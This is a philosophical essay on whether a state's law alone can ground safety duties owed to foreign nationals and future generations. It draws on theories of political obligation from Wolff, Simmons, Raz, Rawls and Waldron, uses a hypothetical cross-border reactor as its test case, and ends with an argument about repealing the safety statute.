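# Can safety obligations to future generations and foreign nations rest on state law alone?

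## What does it mean for a safety obligation to rest on more than law?

Most rules about dangerous technology belong to the law of a single state, meaning its constitution, statutes, regulations and court decisions. For example, a ministry licenses a reactor or chemical plant, limits what may leave the site and sends inspectors. Such rules bind people within the state's reach while they are in force. But fallout can drift over a border within hours, and buried waste can stay dangerous long after the government that approved the burial has gone.

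The nuclear industry is a clear example of the mismatch. Under the *Safety standards* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, whoever runs an installation has the prime responsibility for safety, and regulating safety is a national matter, although radiation may cross borders. The seventh of the ten principles in the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) covers people and the environment "present and future". But the principles bind only the IAEA in its own operations and states in the operations that it assists. States decide whether to adopt them for everything else.

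Some people are exposed to risks under rules they had no part in making, because they live under another state or are not yet born. Both groups can be called outsiders. A family that fishes downstream of a foreign chemical works is an outsider to the law that governs the works, and so are the grandchildren the family may one day have. Many people would think that somebody has a duty to keep them safe. If that duty comes only from regulation, it exists only where a state has chosen to regulate, and it lasts only until the state withdraws the regulation. If the duty exists without regulation or outlasts it, something outside the law has to explain why.

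### Legal and moral obligation

A legal obligation, such as a driver's obligation to carry insurance, exists because a legal system recognises it. A moral obligation is something a person or body is morally required to do whether or not any law says so. For example, someone who could easily pull a child out of a pond ought to do it, even in a country with no statute on rescue. Some philosophers use "obligation" only for what people take on voluntarily, as in a contract, and "duty" for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) treats the two words as interchangeable, as ordinary speech does.

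Legal and moral obligations often coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. The English jurist John Austin distinguished them in 1832: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." *Legal Positivism* (Green 2003) uses this line to introduce the positivist thesis that the existence and content of law depend on social facts and not on how good the law is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists will say that even the subjects of a tyrannical or hopelessly inept regime have legal obligations to pay taxes and to drive in certain ways, because this accurately describes the legal system they live under. It does not follow that they have any moral duty to do these things because the law requires it.

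Natural lawyers tie law more closely to morality than positivists do, but they also grant that law can go morally wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) points out. So a legal obligation may not bind morally. Political obligation is the supposed moral duty to obey the law of one's own state because it is the law, and philosophers disagree about whether citizens in general have it.

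### What makes a duty exist

The ground of an obligation is the fact that makes it exist. In *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, Flanigan explains this relation with phrases such as "in virtue of" and "because of", and stresses that it is not causal. In his example, I promise to do something and you later demand that I do it. My promise grounds the duty, not your demand, since I would have had the duty even if you had said nothing.

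A ground is also different from a motive. Simmons observes in *Political Obligation and Authority* that much obedience to law comes from fear of sanctions, habit or attachment to one's country. These motives explain why people comply without showing that they ought to. Simmons also notes that a moral duty not to murder is not a political obligation if it comes from the wrongness of murder rather than from the law, even though every legal system forbids murder.

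A reason to obey a rule is content-independent if it comes from who issued the rule rather than from the merits of what the rule requires. If a driver ought to stop at a red light on a deserted road at night simply because the law requires it, that reason is content-independent. A single safety rule can involve both kinds of reason. For example, a regulation might require plant operators to test their relief valves every Monday. The reason to test the valves is what happens when one fails, but the reason to do it on Mondays, if there is one, is that the regulator said so. Repealing the regulation would remove the second reason but not the first, because valves could still fail.

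The legal philosopher Paul Markwick, whose objection Flanigan takes up, pointed out that the usual definitions of content-independence are too broad. They count a reason as content-independent whenever any other act with the same property would give a similar reason. The reason not to cause needless suffering meets that test, although it was meant to be a standard example of a content-dependent reason. Flanigan concedes that content-independence is not special to law. On his account, the claim that remains is that some distinctive property of the law grounds people's reasons to do what it requires.

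He adds that a demand can give someone a reason only together with whatever makes the demand legitimate. A person who holds that safety duties come from law therefore still has to name some fact about the lawmaker that gives its rules moral force, such as that people consented to its rule or that it treats them justly. They then have to ask whether that fact also holds for outsiders.

### To whom a duty is owed

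An obligation requires its bearer to do something. Some obligations, called directed duties, are also owed to someone in particular, whom a breach would wrong. *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker 2017) gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. Someone who breaks it does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie. A directed duty can also exist without a promise. In an example from de Kenessey (2019), a bystander with a life preserver within reach owes it to a drowning person to throw it.

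An act can be wrong without wronging anyone. Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, imagines telling a lie to someone who is prying unjustly into one's affairs. The liar may have cause for shame, Thompson thinks, but has not wronged the pryer. He also observes that legal duties can have a direction that depends on the legal system, so one person may be bound to another differently under the laws of the United States and those of Pennsylvania. Similarly, a company that breaks its safety licence conditions may, under the law of the regulator's country, have wronged that country's public but nobody across the border. That law cannot settle whether the company has morally wronged the people across the border.

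### Three claims inside "regulation is enough"

People who say that regulation is enough to protect outsiders could mean any of three things. The ground claim is that law creates the duty, so without the law there would be none. The content claim is that law specifies everything the duty requires, so anyone who has followed the rules has fulfilled it. The enforcement claim is that rules backed by inspectors and courts will get people to perform the duty, whatever it is and wherever it comes from. Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false.

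For example, a country's constitution creates its highest court's duty to apply the law, because the court had no judges before the constitution existed. We can assume the constitution is just enough to make this duty morally binding. But the text does not specify what applying the law will require in every hard case, and no higher body punishes the judges if they fail. So the ground claim holds for this duty, but the other two claims do not.

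Suppose a statute forbids anyone to put a certain poison into a river, in any quantity, and decency requires nothing more. The content claim is true in this case. But people had a duty not to poison those downstream before the statute passed, and if the state has since run out of money for inspectors, someone may poison the river anyway.

A safety obligation can depend on law for enforcement alone. Suppose a law makes a dam's owner pay for all the damage from a flood but sets no rules for building or running the dam. Afraid of ruin, the owner takes every precaution a careful person would take. The law secures these precautions without specifying them, and it did not create the owner's duty not to flood the valley.

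Sanctions normally reinforce legal duties that already exist. Austin came close to equating the ground of a legal obligation with its enforcement. On his view, to be under a legal obligation is to be subject to a sovereign's command, with some chance of suffering harm for disobedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal obligation calls this theory largely defunct and credits the objections to H. L. A. Hart. One problem is that the highest court has a duty with no sanction behind it. Another is that going to prison for murder does not satisfy the legal duty not to murder. An English court said in 1984 that nobody can buy a right to disobey the law by paying the penalty. The same reasoning applies to a firm that enters its expected fines as a cost of doing business.

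Enforcement can also exist without any duty to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes a justified military occupation, or a prisoner-of-war camp, where the authorities may be right to use force on people who have no duty to obey and may even be justified in trying to escape.

The distinction between an obligation's ground and its content is harder to maintain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant argue that moral rights are partly indeterminate until a common legal order fixes them. This argument has some merit in the case of safety. Hardly anyone would reject a duty not to expose others to too much risk, but that duty contains no number, and two honest engineers can disagree about how much is too much. A legal limit settles the matter for practical purposes. On this view, law completes a duty that already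 partly exists, but only for people who share the legal order, which excludes outsiders.

### Countries A and B

Suppose a company in country A wants to run a project such as a reactor, a laboratory that handles dangerous germs or a store for long-lived waste. The company has a licence under A's law and has met every condition. The project would bring jobs and revenue to the people of A, but it carries a small risk of a disaster that would harm people in country B and people born a century from now. What does the company owe these two groups, who had no vote on the licence conditions?

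The relation between A and the people of B is already lopsided. As Simmons describes, states claim rights over their own subjects and rights against foreigners, who must not interfere with the state's making and enforcing of its laws. Under those claims, the people of B have a duty to leave A's licensing system alone, but the claims do not cover what, if anything, they get in return.

Then A requires a second containment wall. The company's legal obligations change when the rule takes effect, but whether its moral obligations also change depends on which of the three claims is true. If law is the ground, the company has a duty it did not have the day before. If law supplies content, the company owed outsiders due care all along, and due care now includes this wall. If law only enforces, the company owes what it did before, and an inspector will now check that it complies.

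Some years later, a new government repeals the rule. The wall is still standing but is expensive to maintain. If the rule was the only basis for the duty, the company may let the wall crumble. If the rule specified what an older duty required, the company must still take care, but whether that requires keeping this wall is again open to argument. If the rule only enforced the duty, the company owes exactly what it owed before, but nobody now checks whether it complies.

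A rule can also matter as evidence. A's regulator may know more about containment than the company does, so the company can learn something about the danger from the new requirement. In that case, repealing the rule gives the company grounds to stop maintaining the wall if the regulator did so because tests showed the wall to be useless, but not if it did so because the industry lobbied for it.

Unlike the people of B, the people of the next century may exist only because of the company's choice. If so, the choice seems to make none of them worse off than they would have been, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. This threatens the idea that the company could wrong them in particular, even if running the project is wrong.

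### The candidate answers

State authority might ground a duty to these people. On this view, the company must protect outsiders because A, which has the right to rule it, has commanded it to, so the duty comes from the source of the command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority sets out the usual understanding, in which the duty arises as soon as the proper authority issues the command in the proper form. The company might ultimately owe the duty to other people rather than to the state, if it obeys because obedience is the best way to respect their rights.

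Safety obligations can also rest on international law, which binds states through treaties and through customs they accept as binding. If state A repealed its own safety law, it would still have its obligations under a treaty with state B. It is less clear what such a treaty requires of a private company, or what it does for people born after it lapses.

A natural duty is one that people have without having agreed to it or joined anything, such as the duty not to injure a stranger. The term is used today largely because of the American philosopher John Rawls. *Natural duties* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) summarises his view that these duties bind people regardless of their voluntary acts and that the rules of institutions do not define their content. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Steinhoff, Rawls held that people owe them "to persons generally" and not just to those who share an institution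 with them. If safety obligations rest on natural duties, they hold across borders and survive the repeal of a law. However, Steinhoff asks how Rawls's theory of justice is supposed to generate such duties, and a defender of this view also has to say how much risk counts as injury.

A promise could also bind the company after the repeal, if it had announced that it would maintain the second wall regardless of the law. Much would then depend on who received the promise. If the company made it only to the public of A, the people of B might benefit without being owed anything. The unborn cannot accept a promise.

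Finally, there may be no duty. The company would then wrong nobody in B, or in the next century, by doing whatever A's law allows, though it might still take care out of prudence or kindness. Philosophical anarchism, the view that there is no general moral duty to obey the law, does not imply this. A philosophical anarchist can deny that A's statute binds anyone merely because it is law and still hold that the company must not endanger people in B.

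The positive answers can be true together. Simmons mentions a person who must not steal because he promised his mother he wouldn't, though theft was presumably wrong before he promised. Similarly, a company could have a natural duty of care to the people of B, be bound by A's law to a particular standard of care, and also have given its word. Repealing the law would then remove one of its reasons and leave the other two.

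## Does a state's law create a moral duty to obey it?

The problem of political obligation here is whether the engineers in country A have a moral duty to build the second containment wall because the statute requires it. The debate goes back at least to Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates, awaiting execution in Athens, refuses a friend's offer to help him escape.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of political obligation usually claim that it is general, covering all laws and everyone who lives under them, that people owe it to their own state in particular, and that it is content-independent. They accept that other duties can outweigh it. Critics deny that this general duty exists, but they can still agree that people often have good moral reasons to do what the law requires.

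### Wolff's argument from autonomy

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, made the most ambitious attack. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Authority is the right to command and to be obeyed. If a state has authority, its subjects have a duty to do what it commands because it commands it.
2. Anyone who has free will and can reason has a duty to take responsibility for their actions. This means finding out what they ought to do and making the final decision themselves.
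3. People who do something because the state commands it let the state make the final decision.
4. So nobody can obey the state and fulfil the duty in premise 2, and no state has authority.

Wolff distinguishes doing what an authority commands from doing it because the authority commands it. He imagines himself on a sinking ship where everyone is following the captain's orders about the lifeboats. He would follow them too, since confusion could lead to deaths, but he would do the same if a passenger had started giving orders and the others had gone along. He would therefore be acting on his own judgment without acknowledging the captain's authority. Similarly, he obeys British law on holiday out of prudence and because order is valuable, and he thinks he has no further reason to obey American law at home. The only exception he allows is a direct democracy in which every citizen has voted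 for every law.

Most critics reject premise 2. The British political theorist John Horton finds it implausible that autonomy should always override other values. The premise also seems to rule out promises and contracts, since these limit what people may later decide to do. For this reason even Simmons, who shares Wolff's conclusion about existing states, calls the argument a failed attempt. Wolff himself grants that it is reasonable to follow a doctor's orders, and wonders whether it is ever reasonable not to defer in a world of technical expertise. This concession badly weakens his argument in the case of safety, because an operator who insists on working out a pressure limit himself before respecting it is no more responsible than one who trusts the manual.

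### Consent

Simmons makes a more modest case. He accepts that citizens of an ideally free and just contractual democracy could have political obligations, but he argues that no existing theory shows that most citizens of actual states have them. He first defended this claim at length in 1979.

Consent could create a duty to obey the law, since everyone agrees that a free promise binds, but few people have made such a promise. Some have sworn an oath on becoming citizens, and others have sworn one under pressure. In *The Obligation to Obey*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1985) recalls that he took his only such oath during national service, when refusing would have meant a court martial, and he does not think it ever bound him.

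John Locke tried to solve this problem in the seventeenth century by arguing that people consent tacitly, without any explicit promise, simply by being in a state's territory. David Hume replied that we might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, when he can leave only by leaping into the sea. Hume also asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language is really free to leave his country.

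Hume's example may not succeed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can bind themselves even when the alternative is terrible. A soldier who promises to lay down his arms if the enemy spares him has to keep his word. But the soldier knows that he is making a promise. Simmons holds that an act counts as tacit consent only if everyone understands it that way, knows how to perform it, and can dissent without unreasonable hardship. Most residents have never thought of staying as committing them to anything.

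The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer argued that a state can treat residence as consent only if it already has the right to set terms for living there, and this right is what consent was supposed to explain. She imagines a window washer who swings into a boardroom, proposes a date for the next meeting and asks for objections. The directors' silence does not commit them, because the window washer had no standing to ask. Locke would answer that the state's right goes back to an original agreement among people who had no government, but then the theory depends on an event that few states could point to.

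Voting looks more like consent than residence does, but it cannot bind people who don't vote, and governments expect them to obey too. Harry Beran proposes that states formally ask their members whether they agree to obey. Those who refused could emigrate, secede or move to a territory for dissenters. No state does anything like this, so in practice Beran's position is close to Simmons's.

David Estlund tries to explain a duty to obey without relying on actual consent. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and gives sensible orders that could save many of the injured if nearly everyone cooperates. A passenger would be wrong to refuse. Estlund argues that this makes the refusal void, so the passenger is under the attendant's authority as if she had agreed. But if the refusal is wrong because people will die without help, their need alone seems to explain the passenger's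 duty.

### Fair play and gratitude

H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own liberty under common rules, anyone who benefits from their restraint owes them the same restraint in return. Citizens benefit from one another's obedience to the law, so on this theory each of them should obey it. They owe this obedience to their fellow citizens and not to the government.

In Robert Nozick's well-known counterexample, 365 adults in a neighbourhood set up a public address system and assign everyone a day to run it. You have enjoyed 138 days of music and news when your own day comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up the day. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a neighbourhood that digs a well because its tap water is polluted. One resident wants nothing to do with the project but starts taking water from the well a fortnight later, so he does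 owe a share of the cost.

The man at the well accepted a benefit, while Nozick's listener only received one. Simmons argues that most of what states provide is like the broadcasts, because nobody can avoid receiving it. Many of the benefits of safety regulation are also unavoidable. People who live near a chemical works breathe cleaner air whether or not they wanted the emission limits.

The political theorist George Klosko replies that acceptance matters only for trivial goods, because some goods are so necessary that we can presume everyone wants them. He describes a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will slaughter its inhabitants. The inhabitants introduce conscription, and one man refuses to serve because he finds it too burdensome. Most of us think he is acting wrongly even though he never asked for protection. Simmons thinks this shows only that people have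 a natural duty to help supply essential goods, which has little to do with fairness. I think he is only partly right about the example, because we would probably still resent the man if the army had enough soldiers without him, and this resentment seems to be about fairness.

A more serious problem is that many breaches of the law harm nobody. M. B. E. Smith, an American philosopher, argued in 1973 that fairness cannot require obedience in such cases. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Smith, “Is There A Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?”*, a set of lecture notes on his article, questions whether unfairness always requires harm. Someone who gets for free what others have paid for may be treating them unfairly even if he leaves them no worse off. This is plausible for tax evasion, but much less so for ignoring a stop sign on an empty desert road, since the driver is not exploiting anything that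 other drivers have given up.

Gratitude is a simpler basis for obedience than fair play, but it also has a problem. Simmons allows that we might owe a benefactor some fitting return. But a benefactor may not give people benefits and then dictate what they owe in return, as the state would be doing if gratitude required its citizens to obey whatever laws it made.

### Membership

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a promise or a transaction behind the duty to obey. People have duties to their parents and siblings without having chosen them, and Horton and the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argue that political communities are similar. Most of us are born into them, they are part of our sense of who we are, and membership brings certain obligations. This easily explains why people owe obedience to their own state rather than to another equally just state.

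One objection is that citizens of a modern state are mostly strangers, with none of the intimacy that seems to matter in a family. Defenders answer that even if intimacy makes friendship valuable, something else may make political association valuable. But then they need to explain what that is, since membership alone cannot be enough. Simmons gives the example of a citizen of the Third Reich whose role is central to his identity, but who has no duty to reveal where Jews are hiding.

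Horton therefore requires that the state provide order and security, and Dworkin that it treat its members with equal concern. Simmons replies that these values, rather than membership, then create the duty. That doesn't follow, because a condition for a duty to exist need not be its ground. A promise, for example, binds only if nobody extorted it, but the promise still creates the duty. Horton and Dworkin must still show that membership creates a duty to obey the law and not just a duty to care about one's fellow citizens.

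Raz's view of membership is more cautious. He thinks that people who identify with a decent community may come to have a real obligation to obey its law, much as friends come to owe each other loyalty. But nobody has a duty to identify with a country, and many people don't identify with theirs.

### Just institutions and democracy

Rawls first defended a version of fair play but later gave it up as an account of most citizens' obligations. He replaced it with a natural duty "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us".

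It is hard to see why this duty should bind people to their own state in particular. Simmons argues that if justice is what matters, just Swedish institutions deserve an American's support as much as just American ones do. Rawls needs to show why it matters morally that Sweden does not claim jurisdiction over an American at home. Jeremy Waldron answers that people who live close together especially need common rules because they interact often and intensely.

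Waldron's answer draws on Kant. In a state of nature, where there is no common legal order, people have to act on their own views about who owns what and who has wronged whom. Even if everyone means well, they will disagree, and the stronger will impose their views on the rest. Kant concluded that people who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to leave this condition and submit to common laws. This duty does not depend on their consent, because refusing would wrong their neighbours.

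Kant held that subjects may complain about a ruler who acts unlawfully but may not resist him. Contemporary Kantians such as Anna Stilz reject this. Stilz thinks law binds people only if it gives them equal rights and a voice in making it. Simmons objects that if one liberal democracy conquered another and gave the inhabitants full citizenship, her view would seem to require them to obey the conqueror immediately. He regards this as absurd.

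The American philosopher Thomas Christiano bases the duty to obey the law on democracy. He argues that people's judgment about justice is fallible and tends to favour their own interests, and that their different backgrounds lead them to different views. If some of them could impose their view on the others, the others would have reason to think that their interests counted for less. In a democracy everyone has an equal say and can see that they do. A citizen who loses a vote and then disregards the result puts her own judgment above that of her fellow citizens and so fails to treat them as equals. The duty has limits, because a majority that denied some people their basic rights would also fail to treat them as equals.

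I find this the most persuasive of the general theories. It explains why someone should follow a law she voted against, which an appeal to the law's justice cannot do. But the argument is stronger for some laws than for others. An official who ignores an election result clearly claims a superior status, but it is much less clear that a cyclist does so by riding through an empty park after closing time. The argument also relies on people having a say, so it is hard to extend to outsiders.

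Klosko and others now combine several of these theories, so that fairness might bind some people while natural duty binds others. Simmons replies that this produces a list of reasons for obedience that sometimes apply, and that philosophical anarchists never denied that such reasons exist.

### Smith's and Huemer's tests

Smith also argued directly against a duty to obey. He proposed two tests of how much an alleged duty matters. The first is whether an act that breaches only that duty is seriously wrong. The second is whether an act that is already wrong for other reasons becomes seriously worse when it also breaches that duty. Running the stop sign on an empty road is at most a minor wrong, and murder is hardly worse for being illegal. Smith concluded that any duty to obey the law is so weak that we would do best to ignore it.

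Smith's tests are less decisive than they look. Someone who believes in political obligation may disagree about the stop sign. The result of the second test also depends on the example, since it is hard to explain what is wrong with tax evasion without mentioning that the law requires the tax. Smith does show that a duty to obey the law adds little to the wrongness of the worst acts.

In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), the philosopher Michael Huemer judges the state by the standards we apply to private persons. Suppose a woman draws up fire safety rules for her street, charges her neighbours for inspections and imprisons people in her cellar if they refuse to pay. Her neighbours would call this extortion and kidnapping, even if the rules were sensible. A state does similar things, so its defenders must show what entitles it, but not her, to do them.

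A Kantian can answer that the woman is imposing her private judgment on people who have equal standing to judge, whereas a democratic state acts on a decision they all took part in. Huemer does not think democracy makes this difference. He also goes further than Simmons, because he considers philosophical anarchism second best and thinks it might prepare the way for doing without the state.

Some of what states do passes the test, though. If a neighbour were about to set fire to the street, the woman would be justified in stopping him by force. So the state may do at least this much, even if it has no special authority.

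### Raz's service conception

Raz agrees with the critics that there is no general duty to obey the law, even in a just state. But he thinks law often has authority over particular people on particular matters. His account of when it does consists of three theses and is called the service conception, because it treats authority as a service to the people subject to it.

According to the dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. For example, a worker whose tools could injure passers-by already has reason not to injure them. A regulator deciding what guards to require on the tools should consider that reason, not what would please the company that makes the guards.

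Under the normal justification thesis, an authority is normally legitimate over someone if that person would likely comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz gives the example of safety regulations for tools he uses at work. The government's experts know more about the hazards than he does, so he has a duty to follow the regulations.

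According to the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive replaces the reasons on which the authority relied, so people should not weigh it against those reasons. Suppose an engineer working alone would set the right pressure limit for a vessel eight times out of ten, and the regulator would do so nine times out of ten. If she follows the regulator only when she agrees, she will still be right eight times out of ten, as if there were no regulator. To do better, she has to follow the regulator's limit in at least some of the cases where she thinks it is wrong.

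This is also Raz's answer to Wolff. If someone will endanger fewer people by deferring, it is hard to see why taking responsibility should require her to act on her own judgment instead.

Some critics, including the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, argue that ignoring facts that bear on a decision cannot be rational. Raz replies that people can look out for clear mistakes and otherwise follow the directive. If a printing error has multiplied the pressure limit by ten, the engineer can see this without redoing the regulator's work, and she should not follow that limit. This seems to me a good reply, although people will sometimes be unsure whether a mistake is clear enough to justify disregarding a directive.

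On this view, a law can also have authority because it gets people to act together, even if the government knows no more than they do. Raz imagines a beauty spot that everyone is spoiling with barbecues. One visitor who refrains makes no difference, so nobody has a reason to refrain. Once the government bans barbecues outside a few places, there is a chance that most people will stop, and each visitor has a duty to comply.

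The resulting duty to obey varies with the person and the circumstances. Raz says that if he were the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals, the law would have no authority over him about their safety. If everyone kept having barbecues despite a ban on them, the reason to comply with the ban would disappear.

Raz distinguishes a government's authority from another reason to obey it, which is that disobedience can damage a government that does a lot of good. He considers blocking the roads to a nuclear power station to stop its construction. Even if the government is wrong about nuclear power, a successful blockade would encourage others to try to coerce it, which is a reason not to take part. But this reason does not show that the government has authority over him on nuclear power. A foreign state could have the same reason not to interfere.

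Critics often complain that the service conception makes legitimacy independent of what people think, so that a government of experts could have authority over citizens who all reject its decisions. This matters less where people share an aim and disagree only about the means, as engineers usually do about relief valves. But a safety rule also requires deciding how much risk to accept and at what cost, and knowing about valves doesn't make someone an expert on that. On that question, Christiano's argument for giving everyone an equal say looks stronger than Raz's appeal to knowledge.

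### If the critics are right

Even if the critics are right that no state has general authority, murder is still wrong, because its wrongness never depended on a statute. Raz says he would feel insulted by the suggestion that he refrains from murder out of respect for the law. He observes that the better such a law is, the more reason people have to do what it requires and the less reason to do it because the law requires it.

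He makes the same point about danger, arguing that anyone who "recklessly engages in a risky activity" acts wrongly each time, regardless of how many other people follow the rules. So even if A's containment statute had no moral authority, the company would still have a duty not to run a reactor recklessly. Wolff would agree, since he accepts that governments often command what people already have an independent obligation to do. This leaves open who is owed the duty and whether they include the people of B.

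Raz points out that the state could also still enforce such duties without having authority over anyone. For example, an inspector who shuts down a reckless operation protects the people it endangers. Simmons adds that philosophical anarchists can condemn acts that undermine the useful work of a decent state.

In one respect the company's duties might even become more demanding. Legislators have to simplify rules so that ordinary people can understand them and officials can enforce them. Raz notes that someone who understands the situation will often have reason to do more than the law requires. If the company knows that its reactor has a fault the regulator never considered, it cannot cite its licence as proof that it has taken enough care.

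Without a general duty to obey the law, people who believe a safety rule is mistaken would not have to follow it just because it is law. Suppose the company's engineers conclude that the second wall is useless. A general duty to obey would require them to build it anyway, unless a weightier duty overrode it. Without that duty, they need another reason to build the wall, and they will often have one. The regulator may be more reliable than they are, the emergency services may have planned around the wall, or other companies may follow their example. But if none of these reasons applies and the engineers are right about the wall, they do nothing wrong by leaving it out, even if a court fines the company.

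Companies will think they know better than the regulator more often than they do. Their confidence alone does not exempt them under Raz's test, which depends on who is in fact more reliable. But a company has to apply the test itself, and it saves a lot of money if it decides that the regulator is wrong.

The legal philosopher John Finnis used a similar worry to defend a duty to obey. He argued that farmers may wrongly deny a duty to keep a river clean, but they will stop polluting it if they have a duty to obey the law and the law forbids pollution. Raz replied that farmers can also be wrong about their duty to obey, and that legislators can be wrong about rivers. A general duty to obey would also bind people to follow legislators on every other subject, including those where legislators make worse mistakes than farmers do. He thinks caution favours submitting to authority in some areas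 and resisting it in others. For containment walls, caution seems to favour submitting, at least while the regulator is competent and has nothing to gain from getting the answer wrong.

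## Can one state's authority create duties to foreigners and future people?

Suppose the critics of political obligation are wrong, and everyone in country A has a moral duty to obey A's laws. Then the company must build the second containment wall, because a statute requires it. The wall protects people in country B and people born a century from now, but it does not follow that the company owes the wall to them. If a man promises his sister that he will water her neighbour's garden and then forgets, he has broken his word to his sister, not to the neighbour. The company may be in a similar position, depending on why the statute binds it.

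### Who is on the other end of the duty

If laws bind people through consent, people owe obedience to those they promised it to. Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, illustrates this with New Zealand and France. On the consent theory, a New Zealander has agreed with his government or fellow citizens to obey their laws, but has made no such agreement with the French. He would take on a duty to obey French law only by doing something like entering France on a visa. Likewise, if the company has made a promise to anyone, it has made it to A. Those who receive a promise can also release whoever made it, so A's parliament can free the company by repealing the statute on behalf of A's citizens, without the consent of B's people.

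On the fair play theory, people owe obedience to those whose restraint has benefited them. Waldron thinks a New Zealander has benefited little, if at all, from French people obeying the law, so he owes them no obedience on this ground. Close neighbours may have a stronger claim. If B has reactors near the border and its operators have run them carefully for decades, the company's staff have been safer as a result, and it would be unfair of the company to take no care in return. But the company would have this duty because of B's restraint, even if A had no statute. Future people have a weaker claim under this theory, because they have not yet restrained themselves for anyone's benefit.

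If the duty to obey rests on membership, the company owes its obedience to fellow members. This basis extends more easily to future people than to foreigners. Many people think of a nation as including its unborn, so the company could owe care to the great-grandchildren of A's present citizens. But it would then owe different duties to people who face the same danger. Two children born on opposite banks of a border river might drink the same water, and the company would owe clean water to only one of them.

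A's parliament could try to close the gap by giving the people of B a right to sue the company. The company would then have a legal duty to them, and if A's law binds morally, perhaps a moral duty as well. So one state's authority can create directed duties to foreigners. But a later parliament could abolish the right in a vote that included nobody from B.

### The particularity requirement

Consent, fair play and membership all leave outsiders unprotected because they tie people to one political community in a special way, a feature that philosophers usually count in their favour. Simmons argues that any political obligation must have this feature, which he calls the particularity requirement. Someone can pay taxes in two countries, but nobody can honestly undertake to defend both against all enemies, or to report for military service in both whenever called. A duty owed equally to every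 decent state would not be what we normally mean by political obligation.

Simmons distinguishes special duties, which come from someone's relationships or past acts, from general duties, which people have regardless of either. General duties apply across borders, so it is no less wrong to murder a Russian than an American. This makes it hard to derive a duty to outsiders from political obligation. Special duties bind the company to A but not to the people of B. A general duty not to endanger people covers them, but that duty would exist without A's statute.

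Waldron tries to show that a general duty to support just institutions can meet the particularity requirement. He imagines a father, Hobbes, who has five children and one cake, and whose rule is that everyone gets an equal slice. Calvin, watching from next door, points out that "everyone" includes him. Hobbes replies that he meant his own children. Limiting the rule to them may be fair if, for example, Calvin's father has already served cake at home.

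Waldron calls such a principle range-limited. A state's legal system applies range-limited principles of justice to the people in its territory. These people are insiders, because the system exists partly to do justice among their claims, and they have to accept its decisions about those claims. Outsiders only have to avoid undermining the system. A New Zealander and a Frenchman can therefore have the same natural duty to support just institutions, although it requires more of the New Zealander where New Zealand is concerned.

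Waldron illustrates what outsiders owe with the case of the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents blew up in Auckland harbour in July 1985, killing an activist. French officials then hindered the New Zealand police, and many people believed they had urged the agents to lie in court. Waldron argues that this interference was wrong because everyone has a duty not to obstruct a fair system of justice, wherever it is. In his view, this duty bound the officials in Paris even though they had never promised New Zealand anything and had probably never benefited from its courts.

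A state needs a good reason to limit the range of its principles. Waldron admits that it is uncomfortable to argue passionately for New Zealand's poor while ignoring people in Bangladesh who have far less. He defends the limits with the Kantian argument that neighbours need common laws because they are most likely to clash. He adds that people must extend the legal framework as their dealings with others expand. He even allows that someone from Bangladesh who disrupted a local scheme to bring about a fairer global one might do nothing wrong.

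Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* course notes suggest that Simmons could call this circular, because states made the range-limited principles they now claim a right to administer. The Kantian argument partly answers this objection, since its reason for limits does not depend on any state having chosen them. But it supports limits that follow the actual pattern of conflict, and fallout can cross A's border. If the reactor threatens a valley in B, the people there already have a dispute with the company, so Waldron's reasoning favours an authority that both sides share over one that belongs to A alone.

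*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) makes a different objection, that Waldron confuses the duty of justice with the duty not to harm. If he does, this hardly weakens the case of the people of B, because they need the company to have a duty not to harm them.

Simmons doubts that a just institution can bind people merely by claiming to apply to them. He imagines a fairly run institute in Montana that helps philosophers and one day sends him a bill for dues. He thinks he would owe nothing. Waldron replies that justice does not require anyone to help philosophers. But if the institute housed homeless people who were entitled to more help than they were getting, and no other body was doing so, then perhaps people would have to pay once they knew about it. That duty would come mostly from the claims of the homeless, with the institute's authority adding little.

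### The repeal argument

A more direct way to test whether A's law creates the company's duty to the people of B is to suppose that the law disappears:

1. If a duty rests only on a statute, it ends when the legislature repeals the statute.
2. The company's duty not to endanger people in B would survive if A repealed its safety statute.
3. So the company's duty not to endanger people in B does not rest only on the statute.

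The argument is valid, and premise 1 is hard to deny, because it mostly spells out what it means for a duty to rest only on a statute. A company might still have to pay a fine after the repeal, but only for something it did while the statute was in force. It might also remain liable for accidents under older court decisions. We can set this complication aside by supposing that A abolishes every law protecting people outside its borders.

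Premise 2 relies on a judgment about cases. Suppose the repeal takes effect at midnight. A minute later the reactor contains the same fuel, the wind is still blowing towards B, and the families there have not agreed to anything. It is hard to see how the repeal could have made it acceptable to put them in danger. Waldron similarly thinks the bombing of the *Rainbow Warrior* would have been wrong even if New Zealand had had no legal institutions. The non-identity problem makes the premise less secure for people not yet born, so the argument works best for people in B who are alive now.

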